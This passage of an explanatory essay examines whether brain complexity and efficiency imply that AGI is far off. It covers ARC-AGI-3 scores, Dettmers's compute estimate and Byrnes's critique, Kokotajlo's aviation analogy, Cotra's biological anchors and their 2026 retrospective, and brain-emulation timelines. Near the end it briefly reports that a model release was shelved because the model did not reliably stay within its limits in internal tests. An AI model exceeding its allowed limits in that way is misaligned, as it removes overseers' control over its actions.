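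Scores have since risen further. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026. These figures may not be comparable with the earlier 62.7%, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts results from either harness.

### What the game scores leave out

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that only actions count towards the score, so a model can think for any length of time between moves. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The foundation estimates that a human player's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent of electricity per game, although model prices cover much more than electricity.

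Developers may also have prepared their models for this kind of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. Opus 5 did no better than two other leading models on a private set of puzzle games. This doesn't show that Anthropic trained it on similar games, but something similar probably happened with the earlier puzzles, because the foundation found Google's Gemini 3 using their usual colour code although nobody had mentioned it to the model.

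Even without such preparation, success may not extend far beyond the games. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the series risks measuring skill at one class of puzzle, though defenders of the series reply that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so failing them still reveals a real gap. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that taking as few actions as a person doesn't show that a model has learned the same concepts. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, found Astra impressive, but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he says the key question is how robust its abilities are, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks. The foundation doesn't claim Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

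A more basic limitation is that Astra and the human players had both learned a great deal before they saw the games. ARC-AGI-3 measures only how much new experience they need after that, so Astra's result is consistent with the 270,000-fold difference in words, but it weakens the claim that machines always need more data to do the same work. An employer who wants a system to learn a new job cares mostly about how much new experience it needs, because the developer has already paid for the earlier training and can copy the result.

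Much smaller networks can solve some of the older puzzles without first reading trillions of words. They can sometimes find a rule from a handful of examples with hardly any earlier data. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) reports that TRM, a network with only 7 million adjustable numbers that was trained only on puzzles, solved about 45% of the original grid puzzles and 8% of a harder set. CompressARC, which learns only from the puzzle it is trying to solve, solved 20 to 34% of the original ones. Broad training still seems to help a great deal, since Opus 5 solved 97.5% of the original puzzles and about 90% of the harder set.

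## Do complexity and efficiency show that machine intelligence is far off?

The brain is hard to copy and does a great deal on very little energy. These facts count against machine intelligence only if a machine needs whatever makes the brain so complex and efficient. Several writers have argued that a machine does need this, some because scientists know so little about the brain and others because they think it performs so much computation.

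### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, co-founder of Microsoft and the Allen Institute, wrote the essay *The Singularity Isn't Near* with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. They were answering Ray Kurzweil, who expected that by about 2045 machines would overtake human intelligence so completely that nobody could predict what would follow, an event he calls the singularity.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks Allen and Greaves' argument into steps. Fast computers are not enough, because somebody also has to produce the software. There are three ways to get it: understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought none was likely to succeed by 2045.

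Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each step is harder than the last. In a passage that Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they say evolution has shaped every structure in the brain to do a particular thing, whereas a computer contains billions of identical transistors. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their conclusion that understanding the brain's neural structure is "getting harder as we learn more".

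Allen and Greaves thought duplicating the brain would fail for a related reason. As Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* recounts, they pointed out that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because the modeller must also know how the parts work together. The digital worms and flies support this point. But people did not have to simulate a bird in order to fly, which corresponds to the third way of getting the software, AI research. Allen and Greaves said only that this research seemed far from producing an equivalent of the brain, that it was not speeding up, and that the complexity brake applied to it too. AI Impacts finds too little support for these claims to judge them. Even if they are true, they don't establish whether machine intelligence will arrive by a particular year.

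In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only a 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his book. He also repeated his argument that because the genome is so small, the design it contains for the brain must be fairly simple. On software, he cited a planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better algorithms contributed far more to that gain than better chips.

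One planning problem is weak evidence of how fast AI would improve. Fifteen years later, the complexity brake seems to describe neuroscience fairly well, since better measurements keep revealing signals that the models left out. It has been a poor guide to AI research, because researchers could build language models without first understanding those layers of biology.

### Counting the computation in dendrites

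Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for making neural networks cheaper to run, made a more quantitative case. Dettmers (2015), in *The Brain vs Deep Learning*, argues that Kurzweil had badly underestimated the brain by counting only spikes and synapses. Dendrites produce spikes of their own, so he compares a single neuron to a small convolutional network, the type of artificial network then best at recognising images. His estimate for the whole brain is

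8.6 × 10^10 × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (250 × 5) ≈ 10^21 FLOP/s

The first number is the count of neurons and the second is the number of time steps per second. Each neuron has 10,000 synapses and 250 dendritic branches, and each 5 is the number of recent time steps whose activity still matters. Dettmers regarded the result as a lower bound because it leaves out proteins, gene activity and glia. He put the practical speed of the fastest supercomputer at 0.58 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which would have to double 21 times to reach 10^21. He thought this might happen by 2037 if Moore's law continued, but that around 2078 or later was more realistic.

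Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make future AI safe, examined the multiplication in *Comments on “The Singularity is Nowhere Near”* (2021). The formula counts a separate calculation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, although most synapses are nowhere near most branches. A simulation could first calculate what happens at each synapse, then combine the results branch by branch. This replaces 10,000 × 250 with 10,000 + 250, a number about 240 times smaller. The formula also pairs each of five recent moments at the synapse with each of five at the branch. A program that keeps a running record of the neuron's state doesn't need those 25 combinations. Most synapses are also silent most of the time, which reduces the total by roughly another factor of ten. Byrnes concludes that the estimate is about 50,000 times too high, but he asks readers not to treat the reduced figure as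 his own estimate of the brain.

The objection is convincing because it concerns how to organise a calculation and doesn't depend on ignoring any biology. Dettmers also undermines his own averages when he writes in his post that 50 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum, with about four dendrites and 15 inputs each.

Even a correct count of the brain's operations would show only how much computation it takes to imitate neurons, whereas Dettmers's argument requires the minimum that any intelligent machine could use. A commenter on Byrnes's post makes this point, and another finds the analysis much more reasonable as a claim about whole-brain emulation. Dettmers argues that neurons use so much energy that an animal has about as many as it can feed, so natural selection must have optimised them heavily, and he finds it arrogant to expect to do as well with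 much less computation. But natural selection favoured brains that use few calories, which need not be brains that use few arithmetic operations, and it could build them only from cells.

Byrnes quotes a later, stronger claim by Dettmers that AGI "will be physically impossible with classical computers" because chips will soon run into limits such as heat and the speed of light. Dettmers allowed for about a hundredfold further improvement. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that GPU makers have nearly used up one-off improvements such as arithmetic with shorter numbers, that each further gain in AI needs exponentially more resources, and that data for teaching machines physical work is too expensive to collect.

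The data centre Colossus 2 gives a rough idea of how far away 10^21 FLOP/s now is. If all of its 946 megawatts went to B200 chips, at 1,400 watts each to cover cooling and other equipment, it would have about 680,000 of them:

680,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s

This is a theoretical maximum speed, whereas Dettmers used a speed measured on a test that requires a lot of communication between processors. A data centre that ran at only 1% of its maximum would be about 70 times too slow by his estimate, but several hundred times faster than necessary if Byrnes's correction is right.

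### Can mathematics describe a brain?

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith think no amount of computing could solve the problem. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that human intelligence is an ability of the brain and the rest of the nervous system, which together form a complex system. Such a system constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, its parts change how they interact, and it never settles into a fixed pattern of behaviour. They say mathematics cannot model such systems accurately enough to predict them. A computer can run only mathematical models, so they conclude that no computer can have human-level intelligence.

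Even if nobody will ever predict a brain in detail, it doesn't follow that machine intelligence is far off. A chess program beats grandmasters without being able to predict their moves. To do a person's work, a machine has to produce good results, and there are usually many ways to do that.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that a trained network is itself a mathematical model, fitted to examples, and works only while new cases resemble the old ones. People constantly create situations unlike any before them, for instance in conversation, where each remark can change the subject. In a 2019 paper, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, they argued that machines could therefore never master human dialogue outside narrow settings.

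As a forecast, this has gone badly. Language models now converse about almost anything, and *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than debating champions. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that their claim was about "full generality", and that models still go wrong in unusual conversations. But people do too, and an argument from the mathematics of complex systems ought to explain why machines got this far.

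Romain Brette, a theoretical neuroscientist, attacks a different assumption in his book *The Brain, In Theory*, which criticises neuroscientists for describing the brain in terms borrowed from engineering, such as codes and computation. He made part of this case earlier in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019). When researchers say that a neuron encodes the position of a sound, they mean that someone who knows where the sound came from can find a relation between its position and the neuron's spikes. But the rest of the brain receives only the spikes, and the relation changes when the sound becomes louder or other sounds join in.

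If Brette is right, learning a brain's methods by decoding its signals will be harder than many researchers hope, and C3 becomes more plausible. To draw a conclusion about AGI from this, one would also have to show that a machine that computes with codes can't do what a brain does by other means.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks that this whole family of arguments makes the same mistake. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, gives their general form. The brain has some property X that seems important, nobody knows how to give X to a machine, and evolution took a very long time to produce it, so powerful AI is not near. (He writes about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but the reasoning applies equally to AGI.)

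He asks readers to suppose that AGI is easy, and takes only a simple network ten times the size of a brain and ten times as much training. He thinks brains would still look complex, because evolution would favor complexity for other reasons. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy, slow the animal down and make birth more dangerous, so clever tricks that save neurons are worth having. A childhood ten times longer would give predators more chances, so it is better to be born with instincts than to learn everything. Natural selection already tests millions of individuals in every generation, so it finds such tricks without any extra search. An animal must also want food, safety and offspring, and much of the brain's complexity may serve to direct its abilities toward those goals.

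The same reasoning can be put in terms of probability. The odds that AGI is near, after someone learns that the brain is complex, are

odds before × P(complex brain, if AGI is near) / P(complex brain, if AGI is far)

Suppose the probability that brains would be complex, efficient and mysterious is 95% if AGI is near and 99% if it is far. Someone who began by thinking AGI equally likely to be near or far should then lower the chance that it is near from 50% to 49%. Because brains would probably have these features in either case, observing them is very weak evidence that AGI is far off.

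So a sceptic has to show both that AGI probably needs X and that engineers won't find a way to provide it soon after they have large enough networks and enough training. Kokotajlo tries this with data efficiency. The sceptic could argue that an AI running a company or designing chips has to learn quickly, because the world would change, or its mistakes would become too expensive, before it had seen enough examples. This is a better argument than just saying that people learn from fewer examples than machines do. The sceptic could add that making networks larger reduces the data they need, but not enough to match people, and that decades of research have not produced a better method.

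Kokotajlo called this a good argument but did not accept it. He had made up its premises as plausible examples without checking them, and suspected that some were false. The first half of the argument still seems strong. The second half is weaker now that GPT-6 Astra needs fewer moves than most people to learn an unfamiliar game, although it first needed an enormous amount of training.

### Engines and bird muscle

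His example is the aeroplane, which flies without most of the qualities that make birds impressive. Birds use much less energy than aeroplanes, soar for hours without flapping, and land on branches. In the 1890s a sceptic could have listed all of this as evidence that flying machines were far off. Nobody yet understood how birds soared or kept their balance, and there is still no complete theory of flapping flight.

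Kokotajlo guessed that the date of powered flight had depended mostly on how much power engines could produce per kilogram. He expected people to fly soon after engines matched bird muscle on this measure. He then looked up the Wright brothers' engine and found that it was close to bird muscle. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, later collected figures for steam and petrol engines over many decades. They show steady improvement, with the first aeroplane appearing at about the time engines matched birds. Kokotajlo concludes that the Wrights' insight and experiments determined who flew first but had little influence on the decade in which it happened.

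Nanjajjar deserves credit for making the prediction before seeing the data, but the data are rough. He could not find the weight or power of many early engines. Most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, which makes the engines look worse than they were, and the figure for birds comes from a single species. A graph of engines also doesn't show that power was the only thing holding flight back. The Wrights also solved steering, and if that had taken another thirty years, the graph would have shown a thirty-year gap.

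Kokotajlo acknowledges that flight is only weak evidence about AI, and he would like to see other cases in which engineers attempted something that nature already did. Nuclear fusion, which powers stars, is an obvious one. Physicists have known since the 1950s that the important quantities are the temperature and density of the fuel and how long it holds its heat, but no fusion power plant supplies electricity yet. So engineers can know the key variables, improve them for decades and still not have a working machine.

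The difficulty of fusion is a good reply to anyone who expects AGI within a few years of computers matching the brain, but it doesn't support the argument from complexity. Fusion is difficult because of how hot fuel behaves in a container smaller than a star, and nobody could have predicted that from how complex or efficient stars are.

Another reasonable objection is that flight may be an easier problem than human-level intelligence, since flight evolved at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved once. But how often something evolves depends on whether it is useful and can develop in small steps, as well as on how hard it is to build. Radio never evolved, yet engineers had it working within a few years of discovering radio waves. The single case of human-level intelligence is also hard to interpret, because only a species that has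 it can ask how often it evolved.

A reader later pointed out a mistake in the essay, and Kokotajlo admitted it. To show that powerful engines make clever designs unnecessary, he had imagined a craft with a rotor on each tip and a heavy bottom to keep it upright. A low centre of gravity doesn't stabilise such a craft, because the rotors tilt with it and nothing pushes it back. Rocket designers call this error the pendulum rocket fallacy. Kokotajlo was embarrassed by it but still endorses the essay. The mistake slightly favours his opponents, because it shows that extra power doesn't always remove the need for an insight. Such a craft needs something to sense each tilt and adjust the rotors, however strong its engines are.

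### Understanding a brain and understanding how it learns

Even if AGI has to borrow from the brain, it may not have to wait for a complete account of how the brain works. In an earlier essay, *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes separates two projects that people often confuse. One is to explain every calculation a brain performs and how its cells carry it out. The other is to understand the brain's learning method well enough to write a program that uses it.

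He expects the first project to be nearly hopeless, and gives an example from electronics. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used a computer to evolve a circuit of 37 logic gates by random changes and selection. The circuit worked, but in ways no engineer would choose. It seemed to rely on electrical side effects between components, and it behaved differently on chips that were supposed to be identical. Neurons have many more side effects than logic gates, and evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to make use of them.

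The second project may be much easier, because a circuit with complicated workings can do something simple. After decades of study, researchers still can't fully explain the few dozen neurons that drive a lobster's stomach. Yet those neurons produce a rhythm, which, as Byrnes points out, a programmer can do with one line of code. He even says that the main principles of human intelligence may be easier to understand than the whole nervous system of a 100-neuron worm. Researchers know what human intelligence is supposed to achieve, such as holding a conversation or inventing a tool, but it is very hard to tell whether some detail in the worm is useful once in five generations or not at all.

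This is a good answer to Allen and Greaves, who treated a detailed understanding of the brain as one thing. But it rests on Byrnes's view that the neocortex is fairly uniform and learns by a method that people can describe. He thinks this is much less likely to be true of the brainstem and the hypothalamus, which he believes contain many separate instincts. He also admits his expectation of AGI within a few decades is a gut feeling, and that plenty of neuroscientists who know more than he does disagree. If human intelligence depends heavily on those instincts or on hundreds of specialised circuits, as Dettmers believes, there may be no compact method to find.

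### What machines have done without copying brains

In 2021 this debate was mostly about analogies. There is now direct evidence from systems that aren't copies of a brain, and the clearest comes from mathematics.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. When it appeared in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the test saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch replaced the set with a corrected one of 43 problems after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the corrections can't explain most of a rise from 5% to nearly 100%.

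These problems have definite answers, which makes them easier to train for than open research. In October 2026, however, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not yet made public (TNW, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every logical step. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians will need time to judge how many of those with Lean proofs are important.

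These results are hard to reconcile with C2, the premise that people must copy or understand the brain to equal it. Nobody knows how a mathematician's brain finds a proof, yet large networks gained the ability to find proofs when developers trained them on text and on problems whose answers could be checked. Artificial networks did take the idea of adjustable connections from neurons, as a defender of C2 could point out, but that idea is a very small part of what there is to know about brains, and researchers had it decades ago. If C2 requires no more than that, then C3 is false, because people have already gathered the information.

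C1 has lost some of its force for the same reason. Research mathematics was one of the abilities that only human brains had, although a system that excels at it may still lack others. C3 remains true of copying a brain, but it is no longer much evidence about AGI if C2 is false. Machines still need far more text than a child, and often more energy than a brain. Developers paid for both, so the gap in E2 did not keep machines from solving these problems, as E3 would suggest.

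The same systems still have weaknesses, which tend to show up in long, loosely defined work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both sets of results. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's research agents completed successfully. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

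Two research questions are a small sample, and the agents may already be out of date. Still, a large part of people's cognitive work is judging what is worth doing and whether a result can be trusted. A machine without good judgement would not be AGI, even if it could prove many theorems.

### What a sceptic can still maintain

A sceptic can still maintain nearly everything in C3. A faithful copy of a human brain needs data that nobody knows how to collect, and success in mathematics brings such a copy no closer. The arguments of Allen and Greaves, and of Landgrebe and Smith, are a serious concern for anyone who hopes to upload a particular person's mind.

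A sceptic can also doubt that AGI is near, provided the doubt is about something a machine needs. Candidates include judgement in open-ended work and the ability to keep learning for years in the same job. People learn this way, but most language models do not, since their connection strengths usually stay fixed after training. Physical skill is another candidate if the definition of AGI includes it. In each case the sceptic still has to explain why larger networks, more training or a new method won't supply what is missing. Pointing to engineers' failure so far isn't enough, because 95% of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 were also still unsolved by AI in July 2025.

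Dettmers's later argument about the cost of chips meets this standard better than his 2015 calculation does. If chips stop improving and each gain in ability costs exponentially more, progress could stall well short of AGI. Whether he is right depends on chips, prices and training methods, not on how complex the brain is.

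## What do brain-based forecasts say about when AGI will arrive?

Some forecasters use the brain to calculate when AGI will arrive, though sceptics cite it as a reason to expect AGI late. These forecasters estimate how much computing the brain does, assume that AGI will take a related amount, and work out when developers will have that much. They call the quantity they borrow from biology a biological anchor. Such forecasts have given dates from 2010 to the 2050s, and a later version of the best-known one, using newer data, gives about 2030.

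### Waiting for computers to equal the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early brain-based forecast in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Yudkowsky (2021) describes it in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay written as a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters. (Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI researcher known for warning that AI could kill everyone.) Moravec started with the retina, the part of the brain whose computations scientists understood best, and used it to estimate that the whole brain performs 10^13 operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and human-level AI to arrive at around the same time.

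By Yudkowsky's account, supercomputers matched one estimate of the brain's computing power in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. In 2001, Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 operations per second and predicted that a $1,000 computer would match it in 2023. This was too early. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about a twentieth as many operations per second and cost tens of thousands of dollars. Kurzweil's best-known date for human-level AI is 2029.

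Both men counted the computing needed to run a brain, but developers also have to train a machine, which usually takes far more computing than running it. Yudkowsky recalls that in about 2006 somebody added up all the computation that brains had done during evolution, got roughly 10^43 operations, and concluded that AGI was nowhere near. The forecast date therefore depends heavily on what counts as the brain's training.

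### Cotra's six anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AGI would probably meet this definition.

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains Cotra's six estimates of the computing needed to train such a model with 2020 methods. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor is all the computation done in nervous systems since the first neurons. To estimate it, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the brain of a tiny worm. Her total is about 10^41 FLOP, or about 5,000 FLOP/s per animal if neurons appeared 600 million years ago.

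People sometimes treat the evolution anchor as an upper limit on the computing needed for AGI, since engineers can search more cleverly than evolution did. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's* objects that the evolving animals also needed an environment, and simulating one would take a lot more computing.

Three neural network anchors start with a model that does as much computation per second of experience as a brain. Cotra then used scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the size of a network and the amount of data it needs, to estimate how many examples the model must learn from. The total is

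training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × number of examples × seconds of experience per example

The last quantity is the "effective horizon length", meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. One sentence is enough if the task is to answer a true-or-false question about it, but it might take months if the task is to run a company. Suppose a model uses 10^15 FLOP per second of experience and needs 10^13 examples. Training takes 10^28 FLOP if each example lasts one second, and 10^34 if each lasts a million seconds, or about 12 days. Cotra considered this the largest uncertainty in her forecast, so she used a short, a medium and a long range.

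The genome anchor also assumes a model that computes as fast as a brain, but with only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, a little under a billion. A smaller model needs fewer examples, but each example takes years of experience, because an animal has to live much of its life before it's clear whether its genome is a good one.

| Anchor | Median training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
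|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, 1 second to 17 minutes per example | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are much too low.

Cotra then estimated when somebody could pay for this much computing. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. Her forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 78% chance by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

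### Testing the lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check against real training runs. Carlsmith thinks that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain, and 32 years is about 10^9 seconds:

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

Google used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train PaLM, a language model it announced in 2022. By September 2025 the largest published estimate of any model's training compute was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 500 times the figure for a human lifetime, but few people would say that AGI had arrived by then.

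The lifetime anchor still fails with a higher estimate of the brain's computation, unless that estimate is very high. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of the range Carlsmith considers plausible, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP, less than developers had already used. If AGI had not arrived by then, matching a brain's lifetime of computation is not enough with present methods. Perhaps machines learn less from each operation than brains do, evolution did much of the brain's training before birth, or developers trained their models on the wrong things. None of this shows how much more computation AGI needs, which could be ten times as much or a billion times as much.

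Cotra expected the simple calculation to be too low, and gave the lifetime anchor her smallest weight. Epoch AI reports that she started from about 10^27 FLOP and settled on a median of 10^28, which is 10,000 times the simple product. One of her reasons was that human-made things are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Another was that a lower figure would have made it quite likely that AlphaStar, a 2019 program that played the video game StarCraft, had used enough computing to be transformative, and AlphaStar clearly was not transformative.

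### Why the median moved forward

In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040. She had decided that AI wouldn't need to do all of science to be transformative, because automating most AI research would quickly lead to the rest. She had also found that her report underestimated by nearly a factor of ten how much computation a dollar could buy in 2020. Deep learning had also kept improving with scale, though it could have stalled.

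Cotra's largest error seems to have been about algorithms. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how John Crox compared the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. He graded Tom Davidson's 2023 version, which added AI speeding up its own development and had a median forecast of 2043. Cotra and Davidson were about right on spending and the price of chips, but they expected better algorithms to make training 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the real figure was about 3 times.

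"Effective" computing, which combines the growth in actual computing with these improvements in efficiency, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Over five years, that compounds to a 140,000-fold increase instead of a 600-fold one. With the new figures, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 for AGI's arrival.

Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study that found the computing needed for image-recognition programs to reach a fixed level of performance fell 44-fold in seven years. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since nobody can measure progress towards it directly. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like the one used in that study.

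The correction also affects the lifetime anchor. If efficiency tripled every year from 2020 to 2025, the largest training run was worth

5 × 10^26 × 3^5 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

by the methods of 2020. This is about 12 times Cotra's adjusted figure for a lifetime, so even that version of the anchor now looks too low. The next anchor, at 10^32, was still about 800 times out of reach. At 10.7-fold a year, developers would reach it in 2028, and the medium-horizon anchor around the end of 2030.

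At that rate, uncertainty about the brain has little effect on the date. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's computing power spans a factor of 10,000. Effective computing grows by that much in about four years, or in about seven at the slower rate Cotra expected. Errors in the growth rates moved her forecast date more than the biology did, even though the forecast appears to depend mainly on biology. The retrospective also finds that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result.

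### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks that no version of this method can work. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy too differently for the comparison to mean anything. He argues that they also use computation very differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because people know so little about how brains use it or how a future AGI would.

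He adds that AGI doesn't require a fixed amount of computing. The amount falls as researchers learn more about how to build it, and nobody has a graph of that knowledge or of how much computing each advance saves. Brain-based forecasts are also likely to be too late, because developers look for methods that need less computing instead of waiting decades to run one that needs more. Cotra does include steady improvement in algorithms, but Yudkowsky doubts that this can represent the effect of new ideas. Her rate implies that someone in 2021 could have reproduced any recent result with the techniques of 2006 and about 50 times the computing, which he finds absurd.

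Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra's method gives a rough upper bound and isn't meant to pinpoint a date. He argued that if a developer could afford to build transformative AI by brute force in a given year, somebody will probably have built it by then, using that method or a cheaper one. Cotra makes the same argument in her report, and adds that her figures should underestimate the chance of transformative AI in the long run because researchers may find an entirely different approach.

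A bound like this is useful only if the brute-force method would work. Yudkowsky suspected it wouldn't, and that a scaled-up GPT-3 would level off at roughly the level he imagined for GPT-4. AI systems have since gone far beyond GPT-4. Developers also added new kinds of training and let models reason for longer before answering, so this progress doesn't test scale alone. But *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds no change since 2020 large enough to be the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind. He was right, though, that 2050 was probably too late. *Biological Anchors*, an earlier review of the dispute, says he gave few dates of his own, but mentions a not entirely serious bet at even odds on 2030.

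They also disagreed about the record of such forecasts. Yudkowsky cited Platt's law, a joke that AI is always 30 years away, and Cotra's median was exactly 30 years away. Karnofsky replied that his own median was 40 years, and that some people who relied on her report expected transformative AI within 15. He also defended Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020, arguing that if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2040, the forecast was very good for a time when most people ignored the possibility. That is fair to Moravec, but a single forecast can come close by luck, so its success would be only weak evidence for the method.

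The comparison with 20 watts is a good objection to assuming that a machine needs as much computation as the brain, but a weaker one to using computation in forecasts at all. More computing has improved AI models fairly predictably for years, and researchers measured that relationship on machines. Yudkowsky still thinks the report did harm. In December 2025, he argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that estimates like Cotra's had wrongly guided Open Philanthropy's spending.

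### When could a human emulation arrive?

A faithful emulation of a person could do the cognitive work that the person can do, so one that ran at a useful speed would be AGI. AGI therefore can't arrive later than such an emulation, but it could arrive earlier by another method.

Estimates of when brain emulation will arrive are rough. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap on emulation, later built a model that sampled many possible rates of progress and gave a median date of around 2060. In an essay for Asimov Press, a co-author of the 2025 emulation report considers a human emulation likely within the next few decades but not the next few years. In 2023 he had found the idea absurd. More specific guesses rarely fall before the mid-2040s.

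Most people who compare when AGI and brain emulation will arrive expect AGI first. Emulation researchers have yet to copy even a worm convincingly, and they have very little money, while AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Each improvement in AI can bring in revenue that helps fund the next, whereas a partial emulation has few customers. Even a complete emulation would be expensive to run, since its synapses alone could fill the memory of 25,000 GPUs.

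If AGI comes first, it could bring emulation forward. More capable AI systems could take over the proofreading, design experiments and fit models to the results. But some steps would take time however capable the AI. Neurons grown from stem cells need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them, and preparing brain tissue for a microscope takes weeks. Researchers would also want to emulate mouse brains and check the results before scanning a human brain, because the scan destroys it. A human emulation would therefore probably come at least a year after AI far better than any scientist, and possibly much later. Even with these delays, a forecast that emulation will arrive around 2060 could be decades too late if AGI arrives around 2030.

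### Emulation as a hedge

In *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (2024), Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who co-founded the Carboncopies Foundation, argues that people should work on emulation now in case AI progress slows. He starts from an estimate by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that effective computing would grow about 100,000-fold in four years. Much of this growth comes from gains that developers can make only once, such as raising spending on a computing cluster to $100 billion or more and switching to chips designed for AI. Aschenbrenner expects much slower growth after the early 2030s. Moore's law at its best gave only a 10-fold to 30-fold increase per decade.

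Koene concludes that if scaling hasn't produced AGI by then, further progress will depend on new ideas, which may have to come from the brain. He recommends emulation over neuroscience in general because he thinks the brain's abilities come from several methods working together. A detailed copy of real circuits would let researchers follow one thought from beginning to end and test their explanations in a way that studying one region at a time doesn't allow.

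This is a reasonable case for funding some brain research as insurance, since current spending is low. The case for emulation in particular is weaker if Byrnes is right that researchers can borrow the brain's learning method without explaining the whole brain. But Koene is right that the brain would matter more to forecasts in a slowdown. If computing grew only 10-fold to 30-fold per decade, a thousandfold error in the estimate of what AGI needs would move the date by 20 to 30 years instead of about three.

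### Current forecasts

Forecasters now rely less on comparisons with the brain and more on what AI systems can already do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put that length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR said that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

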